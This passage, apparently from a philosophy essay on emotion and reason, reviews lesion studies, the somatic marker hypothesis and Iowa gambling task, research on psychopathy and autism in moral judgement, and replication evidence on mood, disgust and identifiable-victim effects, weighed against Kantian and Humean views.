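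*Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes a similar patient, EVR, whose case Paul Eslinger and Damasio published in 1985. EVR had surgery for a brain tumour at 35. He then lost his job, went bankrupt, left a long marriage for a short relationship with a disreputable partner, and moved in with his parents. He still did well on nearly all the standard tests. His history is so like Elliot's that they may be the same man, and they should not count as independent cases. But Damasio found the same combination of flat emotion and bad decisions in all twelve of the patients he had studied who had damage like Elliot's.

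In one of Damasio's experiments, people with ventromedial damage sweated normally at loud noises but not at disturbing pictures. The researchers had chosen all of these patients partly for their bad decisions in everyday life, so the experiment cannot show how many people with the same damage react weakly to such pictures and still manage their lives well.

The patients still have emotions, and many are irritable and easily frustrated. Schneider and Koenigs cite one study in which patients reported far fewer negative feelings than before, and another in which they reported normal feelings when researchers put them in various moods, but more negative feelings in general than other people did. Antoine Bechara and Damasio have suggested that the damage spares reactions to events but weakens reactions to the thought of future events. This would be enough to impair decisions, because someone who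 is upset by losing money but not by the prospect of losing it feels the warning only after deciding.

### Somatic markers

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, explains how feeling might help people choose. "Somatic" means bodily. Suppose a man once lost his savings to a charming business partner:

1. When he lost the money, he felt sick. His ventromedial cortex stored a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state.
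2. Years later, another charming stranger offers him a partnership. He remembers the relevant facts, and the link brings back something like the earlier sickness.
3. The sickness marks the partnership as bad. If he notices it, it acts as an alarm, and if he doesn't, it can still bias him against the offer.
4. He drops the partnership without working out its costs and benefits, and reasons about the options that are left.

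Damasio thinks markers can also favour good options and help people keep future outcomes in mind. Without markers, people have to either compare every option by logic alone, which is slow, or choose on impulse. Elliot seems to have done both, comparing options slowly when he worked with his documents and acting on impulse with his savings.

Damasio thinks the bodily change in the second step need not happen, because the brain can produce the pattern of activity that the change would have caused. He calls this the "as if" loop. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, calls his hypothesis an attempt to resurrect a weakened form of William James's theory of emotion, despite strong evidence that bodily responses matter little to emotional feeling. Damasio can use the loop to reply that a marker does not need a bodily change. But this makes his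 hypothesis harder to test, because researchers who find no bodily change cannot conclude that there was no marker.

### The Iowa gambling task

Standard tests did not detect the patients' difficulty, so *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game that detects it, now known as the Iowa gambling task. Each player gets $2,000 in play money and tries to make as much profit as possible by turning over cards from four decks. The game stops after 100 cards, but players do not know this in advance. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty.

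| Deck | Winnings from ten cards | Penalties in ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | five, totalling $1,250 | $250 loss |
| B | $1,000 | one of $1,250 | $250 loss |
| C | $500 | five, totalling $250 | $250 gain |
| D | $500 | one of $250 | $250 gain |

Decks A and B pay $100 a card and C and D pay $50, but after penalties, A and B lose an average of $25 a card while C and D gain $25. At that rate, 100 cards from the bad decks would cost $2,500, more than the whole loan. Players cannot easily work this out during the game. Damasio asked people with superior memory and intelligence to keep track, and he reports that even they could not give the net result for each deck.

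The researchers compared 44 healthy people with six patients who had ventromedial damage. The healthy players tried all the decks, gradually came to prefer C and D, and had settled on them by about halfway through. The patients kept choosing mainly from A and B, lost the whole loan and had to borrow more. Greed for the $100 wins does not seem to explain this, because they also played badly in a version that put the penalties up front and made the rewards unpredictable. The researchers concluded that the patients were guided only by immediate prospects.

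*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) reports the same laboratory's measurements of sweating in seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so electrodes can detect even a slight reaction. The healthy players began to react in the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and these reactions grew as the game went on. The patients did not react before choosing, but reacted normally when they lost money.

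Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, then asked whether the reactions came before knowledge. They stopped the game after 20 cards, and after every ten from then on, to ask players what they knew and felt about it. They reported that healthy players reacted to the bad decks and began to avoid them before they could say what was wrong. Some of the patients could eventually say which decks were bad but kept choosing them. The researchers concluded that an unconscious bias guides people before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without this bias may not be enough to make them choose well.

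### What the players knew

A player asked to say everything she knows may leave some of it out. So Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students much more specific questions at the same points in the game. The students rated each deck, estimated how much they would win or lose on it, and said which deck they would choose if they had to stay with one.

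Students who chose well nearly always knew enough to explain their choice. They favoured the better decks more consistently in their answers than in their choices, perhaps because some were still trying out other decks. Another 20 students who answered only the original, vaguer questions did about as well, which suggests that the detailed questions had not taught the first group the game. Maia and McClelland also point out that the 1997 result for players without even a hunch was not statistically significant.

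This removes the main evidence that bodily reactions precede conscious knowledge, but it does not show that the students used that knowledge to choose. Someone can avoid a deck because it makes her uneasy and work out the reason only when asked. Maia and McClelland accept this, and claim only that their results can be explained without unconscious markers.

Players may sweat more before choosing from the bad decks because those decks have larger wins and losses, not because they are bad. When other researchers gave the good decks the larger wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, and still preferred them. Damasio and his colleagues replied that these reactions might have marked the decks as good. But if sweating can mark both good and bad decks, players cannot tell from sweating alone whether to take a card or avoid it, and Damasio's group had not identified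 another bodily signal from which they could.

Later experiments have given the hypothesis little support. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured players' sweating and questioned them after every ten cards. The players did well, and most knew something about the decks from about the twentieth card, but their skin reactions before choosing did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, a 2023 study in which the payoffs changed during the game, also found no support for the hypothesis.

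### When a good deck turns bad

None of this explains why the patients play badly. Maia and McClelland doubt that the patients ignore the future, because each penalty comes with the card that causes it. A player who cared only about the next card would still do best choosing from deck C or D.

The bad decks in the Iowa Gambling Task look good at first. According to the payoffs listed in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, a player who starts with deck B wins $800 before the first penalty, which comes on the ninth card. To play well, she has to give up a deck she has been winning from, which psychologists call reversal learning. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) found that difficulty with reversal learning largely explained the ventromedial patients' poor results.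 When they rearranged the cards so that the bad decks, A and B, no longer looked good at first, the patients played about as well as healthy people.

This is a serious problem for the somatic marker hypothesis. If the patients can learn to avoid the bad decks when the losses come early, they either still have markers or can manage without them. But saying that the patients fail at reversal learning does not fully explain why they fail. In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, people with damage in this part of the brain could respond in the old way even when they were able to say that the rewards had changed. The new losses apparently did not deter them, possibly because of a lack of emotion.

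Reversal learning doesn't easily explain Elliot's afternoon with the documents either, since no way of sorting them had been rewarding him. Other experiments suggest that patients have a broader difficulty comparing options and updating how much they value each one. Schneider and Koenigs describe patients who prefer one thing to a second and the second to a third, but do not reliably prefer the first to the third. Patients in another study kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it.

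Fellows and Farah also found that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and further to the side, impaired play, though apparently for a different reason. Schneider and Koenigs report that a study of 344 patients nevertheless linked poor results most strongly to ventromedial damage.

*The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task*, a meta-analysis by Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues (2025), gives more reason for caution about the task. It combined 25 studies of 994 people with brain injuries of many kinds and 1,194 people without. The injured people did worse by 0.57 standard deviations, a moderate difference. But the smaller studies tended to find larger differences, which can happen when small studies that find nothing go unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Moore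 and colleagues could not compare injuries in different parts of the brain, so their result does not show that ventromedial damage is harmless. But it suggests that a poor score on the task is weak evidence about any one person, especially since scores often change when people play again.

### An investment game

Strong reactions to losses can also make people choose badly. Damasio once treated a man with ventromedial damage who drove across a patch of ice where other drivers had panicked, braked and skidded. The man remembered not to brake and drove calmly on.

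Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), tested whether such patients could also do better with money. Each participant started with $20 and played 20 rounds, knowing they would receive a gift certificate for whatever they had left. In each round they could keep a dollar or invest it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50.

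Investing a dollar returns $1.25 on average, half of $2.50, compared with $1 for keeping it. Someone who invests in every round therefore finishes with an average of $25 instead of $20. Eight wins bring in exactly $20, so she loses money only if she wins seven or fewer tosses, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. A person who needed all $20 for the train home might reasonably refuse to play, but most people would do better to invest every time.

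The researchers compared 15 patients who had damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion with 19 healthy people and seven patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain. Eight of the 15 had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the ventromedial region.

| | Patients with impaired emotion | Healthy people | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
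| After losing the previous toss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| After winning the previous toss | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |

The final amounts depended partly on luck. The healthy people and the other patients invested about equally often, but the healthy people finished with $2.73 more. The patients with impaired emotion finished $2.90 ahead of the healthy group, but at the average return, their extra investing accounts for only about $1.30 of that lead. How often people invested is therefore better evidence than the money they made.

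All three groups invested often at first, but the healthy people and the other patients became more cautious as the game went on, especially after a loss. They had no good reason to, because a coin that has just come up heads is no more likely to come up heads again.

All fifteen patients with impaired emotion had done badly on the Iowa gambling task, and the same indifference to losses may explain their results in both games. In the gambling task, a loss is evidence that the deck is bad, so it should change a player's mind. In the investment game, she already knows the odds, so she learns nothing new from a loss. Shiv and colleagues note this difference but say they do not know whether choices with known and unknown odds rely on different brain processes.

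### What a Kantian can accept

Damasio concludes that rationality requires some aspects of emotion and feeling. The experiments do not establish this for every decision, but people plausibly need some feeling to manage their lives well. Elliot's case shows that someone can reason well about what to do, as he did on the tests, and still choose disastrously.

This does not show that feeling makes anything worth choosing. A mathematician needs memory to prove a theorem, but her memory does not make the theorem true. Similarly, a marker might help the man with the charming partner decide in time, but it need not be what makes the partnership a bad idea. Markers can mislead because they record how things turned out for a person in the past. For example, Damasio might say that helping a runaway slave carries a bad marker for Huck.

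A Kantian can accept all of this. Kant himself wrote that every decision leads to action through a feeling of pleasure or displeasure. Korsgaard can count brain damage, along with grief and rage, among the conditions that stop a reason from motivating someone. Elliot may have had an excellent reason to finish sorting the documents, even though it did not keep him at the task.

The evidence is harder for the Stoics to explain, because they expected correct judgement to be enough for choosing well. But a Stoic can reply that Elliot's case shows little about a sage, since he lost his emotions through brain damage rather than by correcting his beliefs about what is good.

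Elliot's case does not decide between Hume and Kant. His reasoning survived while his practical life collapsed, which may look like proof that Hume was right. But he also started businesses, married again and began collecting junk, so he evidently still wanted something. A Humean can say that his calm desires were too unsteady to guide him, while a Kantian can say that he failed to carry out the ends he had set himself.

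Hume's followers might still point out that Damasio traces markers back to pleasure and pain, where Hume thought the chain of reasons stops. A Kantian will answer that this explains how people come to avoid things but doesn't show whether they should. A surgeon who was once punished for admitting a mistake may feel sick at the thought of admitting another, but he still ought to tell his patient.

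## Moral judgement in people who feel less for others

Damasio's patient Elliot had lost much of his feeling about everything, including his own future. People with psychopathy, by contrast, often want things badly but feel little guilt and little concern for the people they hurt. Clinicians usually assess them with the psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, which covers charm, lying, manipulation and impulsiveness as well as lack of empathy and remorse. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, stresses that psychopathy is a matter of degree, with a conventional cut-off for diagnosis.

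The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis, compared psychopathy to colour-blindness. A colour-blind driver can learn to stop when the top light is on without seeing red. On Hume's account, a man who never shares anyone's suffering could likewise learn which actions other people call wrong, but he would not feel the disapproval that makes them vicious. If reason is enough to tell people their duty, however, he should judge as well as anyone, and recognising his duty might even move him to do it.

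The crimes of psychopathic people don't show whether feeling less for others impairs moral judgement, because the checklist used to diagnose psychopathy includes antisocial behaviour. Researchers also need to find out what psychopathic people judge to be right or wrong.

### Pyjamas and hitting

Most of the early evidence came from a test for children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how the psychologist Elliot Turiel began asking children in the 1970s about two kinds of bad behaviour. Children usually say that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong, but would be all right if the teacher allowed it or at a school with different rules. They say that hitting another child would be wrong anywhere, whatever the teacher said, because it hurts. Most children draw this distinction by age four.

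In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders. All had normal intelligence and had faced charges of murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopathic offenders treated the two kinds of behaviour alike.

Neil Levy points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that Blair's psychopathic offenders tended to say that nothing on the list would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. Their mistake was to be too strict about wearing pyjamas rather than too lenient about hitting. Perhaps they could not tell the difference, but prisoners who hope for release also have a good reason to tell a psychologist that they would never break any rule.

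In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested 109 offenders with a forced-choice version of the task, designed so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

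Levy objects that the forced choice made the task easier. He also notes that intelligence helped to explain the scores, and that offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist, which measures lack of feeling, did worse. This last result gives Humeans some support, but it is much weaker than Blair's result seemed to be.

The test may also measure how serious people think an act is, rather than whether they understand morality. Children usually consider hitting more serious than wearing pyjamas. When Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched moral and conventional violations for seriousness, ordinary children did not tell them apart. So Blair's prisoners may have failed because they misjudged how serious the acts were, which a person can do without lacking the idea of a moral wrong.

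### Pushing a man off a bridge

Other researchers have used dilemmas. In one, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to stop the train is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept flipping the switch but not pushing the man, and one explanation is that the thought of pushing him horrifies them. If so, psychopathic people should be more willing to push him.

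In a Dutch study from 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no convictions. All three groups found harming someone by direct contact less acceptable than doing so at a distance, and their judgements did not differ significantly. But a stressful task that raised a stress hormone in the other two groups did not raise it in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care. With only 14 psychopathic offenders, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in judgement.

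A larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. The studies used dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning, but not Turiel's task. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14. If both follow a bell curve, someone with above-average psychopathy has about a 54 per cent chance of being above average in unusual judgement, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even the small overall figure may be too high.

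Marshall and colleagues may also exaggerate how badly psychopathic people judge, because they counted a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of unusual judgement. Most people do refuse to push the man off the footbridge, but a utilitarian would say that those who push him are right.

However, greater concern for the other five is probably not why psychopathic people push him. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews studies that vary whether breaking a moral rule saves more lives. People with more psychopathic traits consistently give less weight to the rule, and in several of the studies they also give less weight to the number of lives saved.

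The kind of harm seems to matter too. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy hardly affected judgements about injuring people but impaired judgements about frightening them. A man high in psychopathy may know that he should not break his neighbour's arm but see much less wrong with terrifying her. Children are taught early not to hit, but rules about frightening people are vaguer, so people may rely more on their feelings to judge when it is wrong. This is some of the best evidence for Hume in the research on psychopathy, although it concerns only one kind of wrong.

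Other studies separate what people think is acceptable from what they say they would do. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) found in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* that, among 102 students, those with more psychopathic traits differed in what they said they would do but not in what they judged acceptable. This fits Cima's conclusion, though what students say they would do on a footbridge is a poor guide to what they would actually do.

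### Whether feeling or reasoning is missing

Shaun Nichols and Jesse Prinz took Blair's results as support for sentimentalism. Nichols thinks a moral judgement combines a rule with a feeling. Children learn not to hit and not to talk out of turn, but only hitting makes another child cry. The crying upsets them, so the rule against hitting seems to hold whatever the teacher says. A psychopathic child learns both rules without the feeling, so the two rules seem alike to him. Prinz goes further, writing that psychopaths "seem to comprehend morality, but they really don't".

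Nichols also tested his theory on disgust. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water, and found that those who were easily disgusted were less likely to say that it would be fine if the host allowed it. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and also asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly; 71 per cent said that it did. When the researchers measured disgust two weeks beforehand, it no longer predicted the answers, but beliefs about harm did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this directly challenges Nichols's view. But sentimentalists can still ask why people think harm matters, and Hume would answer that they sympathise with whoever suffers it.

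Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett agree that psychopathic people's moral thinking is defective, but they attribute this to poor reasoning. Cleckley listed bad judgement and the failure to follow any life plan among the signs of psychopathy. His patients threw away jobs, marriages and their freedom for very little. Maibom argues that people who cannot stick to their own ends, or see what those ends require, will also be unable to reason morally as Kant describes. To decide whether you could will everyone to act on your principle, you have to work out how that would affect your own ends.

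A card game that Joseph Newman and colleagues described in 1987 gives this reading some support. The chance of losing money rose steadily as the game went on, and psychopathic prisoners kept playing much longer than other prisoners. But they stopped about as early as the others when the game showed them their recent results and made them wait five seconds before the next card. Apparently they did mind losing and had not been paying attention, though a Humean could have explained the longer play alone by saying that they did not mind.

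Poor practical reasoning helps to explain why psychopathic people ruin their own lives, but not why they are indifferent to other people's. Many impulsive people gamble away their wages but would be horrified to hurt anyone. A patient swindler, meanwhile, may spend years winning a widow's trust, which shows that he reasons well about how to achieve his ends. To blame his cruelty on bad reasoning, a rationalist would have to show that the ends themselves are irrational. That is as hard to show of a real swindler as of the coherent Caligula, the imagined tyrant whose cruel aims are all consistent.

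Both readings also assume that psychopathic people have a serious moral deficit. Sackris doubts this in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* and calls the evidence mixed at best. He also argues that people have no separate faculty of moral judgement that could fail while the rest of their judgement works normally.

### Kennett's argument from autism

Kennett, in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, offers a different argument against Hume. It runs roughly as follows:

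1. People usually explain the psychopath's lack of morality by his lack of empathy.
2. Autistic people are also supposed to lack empathy.
3. Many autistic people care a great deal about doing what is right.
4. So a lack of empathy cannot by itself explain why psychopaths do not care about morality.

Suppose an autistic nurse does not notice from a patient's face or voice that she is afraid the night before her operation. When she tells him, he arranges for someone to sit with her, because he thinks nobody should have to be alone and frightened in hospital. He is at least as conscientious as a colleague who would have noticed sooner. Kennett thinks a concern to act on good reasons motivates people like him. She calls this concern reverence for reason and considers it closer to Kant's respect than to Hume's sympathy.

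"Empathy" here can mean either working out what someone feels or being moved by it. Autistic people often find the working out difficult. Psychopathic people may be good at it, but knowing that someone is suffering does not trouble them. If the nurse is upset to learn that his patient is frightened, he has the kind of empathy that matters most to Hume.

Several experiments suggest that many autistic people respond emotionally to other people's distress. Sackris describes a 1997 study in which Blair and colleagues showed pictures to psychopathic men and measured their sweating. The men reacted less than other people did to crying faces, but normally to threatening pictures such as a shark's open mouth. In 1999 Blair reported a similar experiment with autistic children, who, like children without autism, reacted more to other people's distress than to neutral pictures.

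Alice Jones and colleagues compared the two conditions in a 2010 study of 96 boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies could work out what other people were thinking, but said they felt little for victims of aggression. The autistic boys had trouble working out what others were thinking, but reported about as much concern for victims as ordinary boys did. These are self-reports, and some boys may have said they cared because they knew they should. The sweating in Blair's experiment is harder to fake, but it does not show that the autistic children wanted to help.

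More recent writers also question the idea that autistic people are cold. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) argues that non-autistic people often fail to empathise with autistic people. A non-autistic nurse may mistake an autistic patient's flat voice for calm, but nobody concludes that the nurse doesn't care about the patient.

This evidence seriously weakens Kennett's argument, because many of the autistic people she describes may be conscientious partly out of concern for others. She can still say that people do not need Hume's quick contagion of feeling, since the nurse learned of his patient's fear only when she told him. But Hume allowed that sympathy can begin with knowledge of what has happened to someone, so he could accept the case. Kennett's argument would be stronger with an example of an autistic person who feels nothing for others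 but still cares about treating them properly. Such people may well exist, since autistic people differ greatly.

### A feeling for order

Even that person might not support Kant's view. In *Varieties of moral agency*, McGeer (2008) replies to Kennett that a concern for order is itself a feeling. Many autistic people dislike disorder intensely, and on McGeer's view this dislike can develop into a concern that everyone should follow rules that make sense. The nurse might then be distressed that a hospital that promises to look after its patients leaves one of them alone and frightened. He would be acting on a passion in Hume's sense, though not on sympathy.

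A Kantian can object that a love of order is not yet a concern for morality. If order were all the nurse cared about, a misfiled chart might upset him as much as a neglected patient. Someone who loved only order might also treat all rules alike, but autistic children don't, since Blair found in 1996 that they pass Turiel's test. McGeer could answer that a person can care more about some kinds of order than others. But she would then have to explain why order among people matters more than order among charts, which will be hard to do without mentioning either concern for people or a reason to treat them well.

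Attachment to rules has some moral advantages. Jefferson and Sifferd argue in *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* that autistic people generally care about being able to justify their actions to others, but depend less on others' approval of particular judgements. This can protect them when the people around them apply moral rules badly. If the staff on a ward habitually ignore one difficult patient, a nurse who still checks on everybody each hour may be the only one treating that patient properly. But the protection depends on the rules, since a boy who consistently applied those of Huck's Missouri would have handed Jim over.

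Kennett and McGeer may also be closer than they seem. Kant treats respect as a feeling, so Kennett need not claim that the nurse feels nothing. She has to claim that his feeling comes from recognising a reason, while McGeer thinks he recognises the reason because of what he already cares about. Watching him on the ward will not show whether the feeling or the recognition came first.

### What these cases can settle

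If psychopathic people make normal moral judgements but do not care about them, this counts against the view that moral judgements always move the person who makes them. Adina Roskies called some brain-damaged patients "walking counterexamples" to this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the phrase to psychopaths. They are also a problem for Hume, who argued that morality does not come from reason because it influences action. Prinz can reply that psychopathic people are not making real moral judgements but only repeating what others say, as a colour-blind driver might when calling a traffic light red. Answering him would first require an account of what a real moral judgement is, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

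Questions about unfamiliar cases might help. A man who had only memorised other people's verdicts should do well on hitting and stealing but badly on cases he has never heard discussed. The result about causing fear is slight evidence for this, but it would need repeating with many other kinds of wrong. Even then, he might have needed feelings to learn about morality as a child but not to make each judgement now.

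These cases also can't show what people could do without emotion. Blair's psychopathic men reacted normally to the shark, and psychopathic people can be angry, bored or greedy. Many autistic people feel a great deal for others. Someone who felt nothing would be a better test of Hume's view, but not of Kant's, because Kant thought a person without any moral feeling would be "morally dead".

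## When emotions distort judgement, and by how much

Most people have plenty of feelings, and worry more about being misled by them than about lacking them. This could happen to the patient in two ways. Her fear of the operation may make a one-in-a-hundred risk seem much greater than it is. Or, if a lorry nearly hit her on the way to the hospital and she is still shaken when the surgeon tells her the odds, she may mistake her fright for a reaction to the operation. In their review *Emotion and decision making*, Lerner, Li and colleagues (2015) call the first kind of emotion integral and the second, which is carried over from something else, incidental.

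It is easier to show that an emotion distorts judgement when it is carried over from something unrelated to the decision. The lorry has nothing to do with the operation, so any influence it has on her decision is a mistake. Her fear of the operation itself may be fitting, and nobody can show that it distorts her judgement without first deciding how much fear is fitting.

### Rain and life satisfaction

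The best-known study of carried-over mood is Schwarz and Clore's from 1983, which they describe in *Mood as Information* (2003). An interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned students at the University of Illinois, either on the first two sunny days of spring or several days into a spell of rain, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. The students were more satisfied on the sunny days, but not if she had first asked, "how's the weather down there?" Reminding students of the rain raised their satisfaction, while reminding them of the sunshine made little difference.

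Schwarz and Clore concluded that people judge their lives partly by how they feel, and can mistake a mood caused by the weather for a response to their lives. They think moods mislead people more easily than emotions do. A woman who is angry with her brother knows that he is the object of her anger. The anger may be most likely to influence her other judgements once it has faded into an irritation with no particular object.

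The weather result has not held up well. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the reported difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. That is larger than the gap between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed, which is about 1.5 points. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no effect of weather on life satisfaction among a million Americans, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

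Simonsohn also cites an Australian survey with 90,000 observations, in which he says the effect was basically zero. The economists Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012) analysed that survey in *Subjective Well-Being* and reported "robust evidence" that daily weather does matter. The disagreement may be mostly about what counts as a small effect, since such a large sample can reliably detect a very slight one. In *Can sunshine make you happier?*, Dolan (2025) describes a Chinese study that also found slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days.

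As Simonsohn says, none of this refutes the theory that people use their moods as information, because the surveys measured the weather and not anyone's mood. Experiments that change people's moods directly are a better test. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, researchers succeeded in putting people into good and bad moods, but this had little or no effect on their answers about their work, health and personality. Moods can also push a judgement in the opposite direction. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment in which students in a pleasant room rated their lives more highly than students in an unpleasant one, but rated their own housing lower, presumably because their dormitories seemed worse by comparison with the room.

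### Fear, anger and risk

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but Lerner and her colleagues review evidence that they have opposite effects on decisions about risk. Frightened people judge risks pessimistically and tend to choose the safe option, while angry people are more optimistic and readier to gamble. This suggests that such decisions depend on more than how good or bad people feel. The proposed explanation is that each emotion involves a view of the situation, which people carry over to the next one. Frightened people feel uncertain and not in control, while angry people feel sure of what happened and able to do something about it. A patient who has just argued over a parking space might therefore agree to an operation too quickly, and one who has just nearly been hit by a lorry might put it off.

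In the autumn of 2001, Lerner and three colleagues tested how fear and anger affect estimates of risk in 973 Americans. They had some people focus on what frightened them about the recent terrorist attacks, and others on what angered them. The frightened group gave higher estimates of risk, even for risks unrelated to terrorism, such as catching flu. But respondents overall thought they had about a one-in-five chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year. Their estimates were already far too high, probably in part because of fear caused by the attacks, and the experiment changed them only slightly.

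Wake, Wormwood and Satpute combined 68 samples in a 2020 meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.22 between fear and caution about risk. Someone more frightened than average would therefore have about a 57 per cent chance of being more cautious than average. The samples included people with anxiety disorders and people frightened in a laboratory, and some of their caution may have been sensible.

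### Bad smells and bitter drinks

Psychologists who side with Hume made the bolder claim that disgust can influence moral judgement. If a bad smell makes people condemn a theft more harshly, feeling seems to be a cause of moral judgement and not just a result of it. Disgust suits this test better than anger because people are usually angry about something they already think is wrong.

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, reported four experiments that induced disgust with, in turn, a foul smell, a dirty room, a disgusting memory and a revolting film clip. Disgust made moral judgements harsher in all four, though in the last three the effect depended on how sensitive people were to their own bodily sensations. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz reported a much larger effect from two small servings of a bitter herbal drink.

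In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) collected every experiment they could find, including 19 unpublished ones. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means that disgusted people judged more harshly.

| Evidence | Difference |
|---|---|
| Bitter drink compared with water, 2011 | 1.09 |
| Published studies | 0.17 |
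| Unpublished studies | 0.03 |
| All 50 studies | 0.11 |
| After correcting for missing studies | −0.01 |

With a difference of 1.09, a randomly chosen disgusted person will judge more harshly than a randomly chosen other person about 78 per cent of the time. With a difference of 0.11, this falls to 53 per cent. Landy and Goodwin think even 0.11 may be too high, because people made to sit at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter as well as disgusted.

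They found larger effects for tastes and smells, but this result depended heavily on the experiment with the bitter drink. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues therefore repeated that experiment with 1,137 people across 11 studies in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. The original had 57 participants. On a wrongness scale from 0 to 100, people who drank the bitters rated the acts at 70.7, those who drank water at 68.9, and those who drank fruit punch at 71.3.

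The small difference between bitters and water was statistically significant in some analyses, and it was larger among people who had not guessed the study's purpose. But the punch, which hardly anyone found disgusting, had at least as much effect. If the drinks changed people's judgements at all, disgust is probably not the reason.

Participants in the original study had apparently also rated how appalling each act was, according to *From the GRIM archive* (2025), a reanalysis on a psychology blog. These ratings did not differ significantly between the drinks, and the published article did not mention them. In another large study, Johnson, Wortman and colleagues tested 1,412 people and found that disgust made no difference to the judgements even of those most aware of their bodies. Kugler, Noussair and Hatch, in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, studied conduct instead of judgement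 in 1,239 people and also found no effect.

This counts against the claim that passing feelings drive moral judgement, but it does little to undermine Hume's view. He had in mind disinterested disapproval, not nausea from a drink, and a Humean might welcome evidence that people can keep the two apart. Landy and Goodwin accept that other feelings, such as anger at the act itself, may still matter a great deal.

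### One child or millions

Emotion about what is being decided can also distort judgement, and charitable giving is the standard example. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars for completing a survey and then gave them a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger, while others read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of Africans. The first group gave $2.83 on average and the second $1.17.

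The researchers told another group beforehand that people give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. In this group, gifts averaged $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The warning nearly removed the bias, but only by reducing gifts to Rokia. In a further experiment, adding the statistics to her story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43.

Millions of starving children do not need food less than one child does, so need cannot explain why people gave $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the millions. It is harder to say which amount was mistaken. If people ought to give more than a dollar or so to the starving, Rokia's donors were closer to the right amount, and the people who thought it over consistently gave too little.

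The effect may be small. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley put the correlation at only 0.05. Maier, Wong and Feldman later repeated two of the 2007 experiments with about a thousand people and found no difference between one victim and many. Their test is not decisive, because participants only said what they would give, whereas Small and her colleagues used real money. But even people who would give the same amount for one child as for millions are ignoring how many need help.

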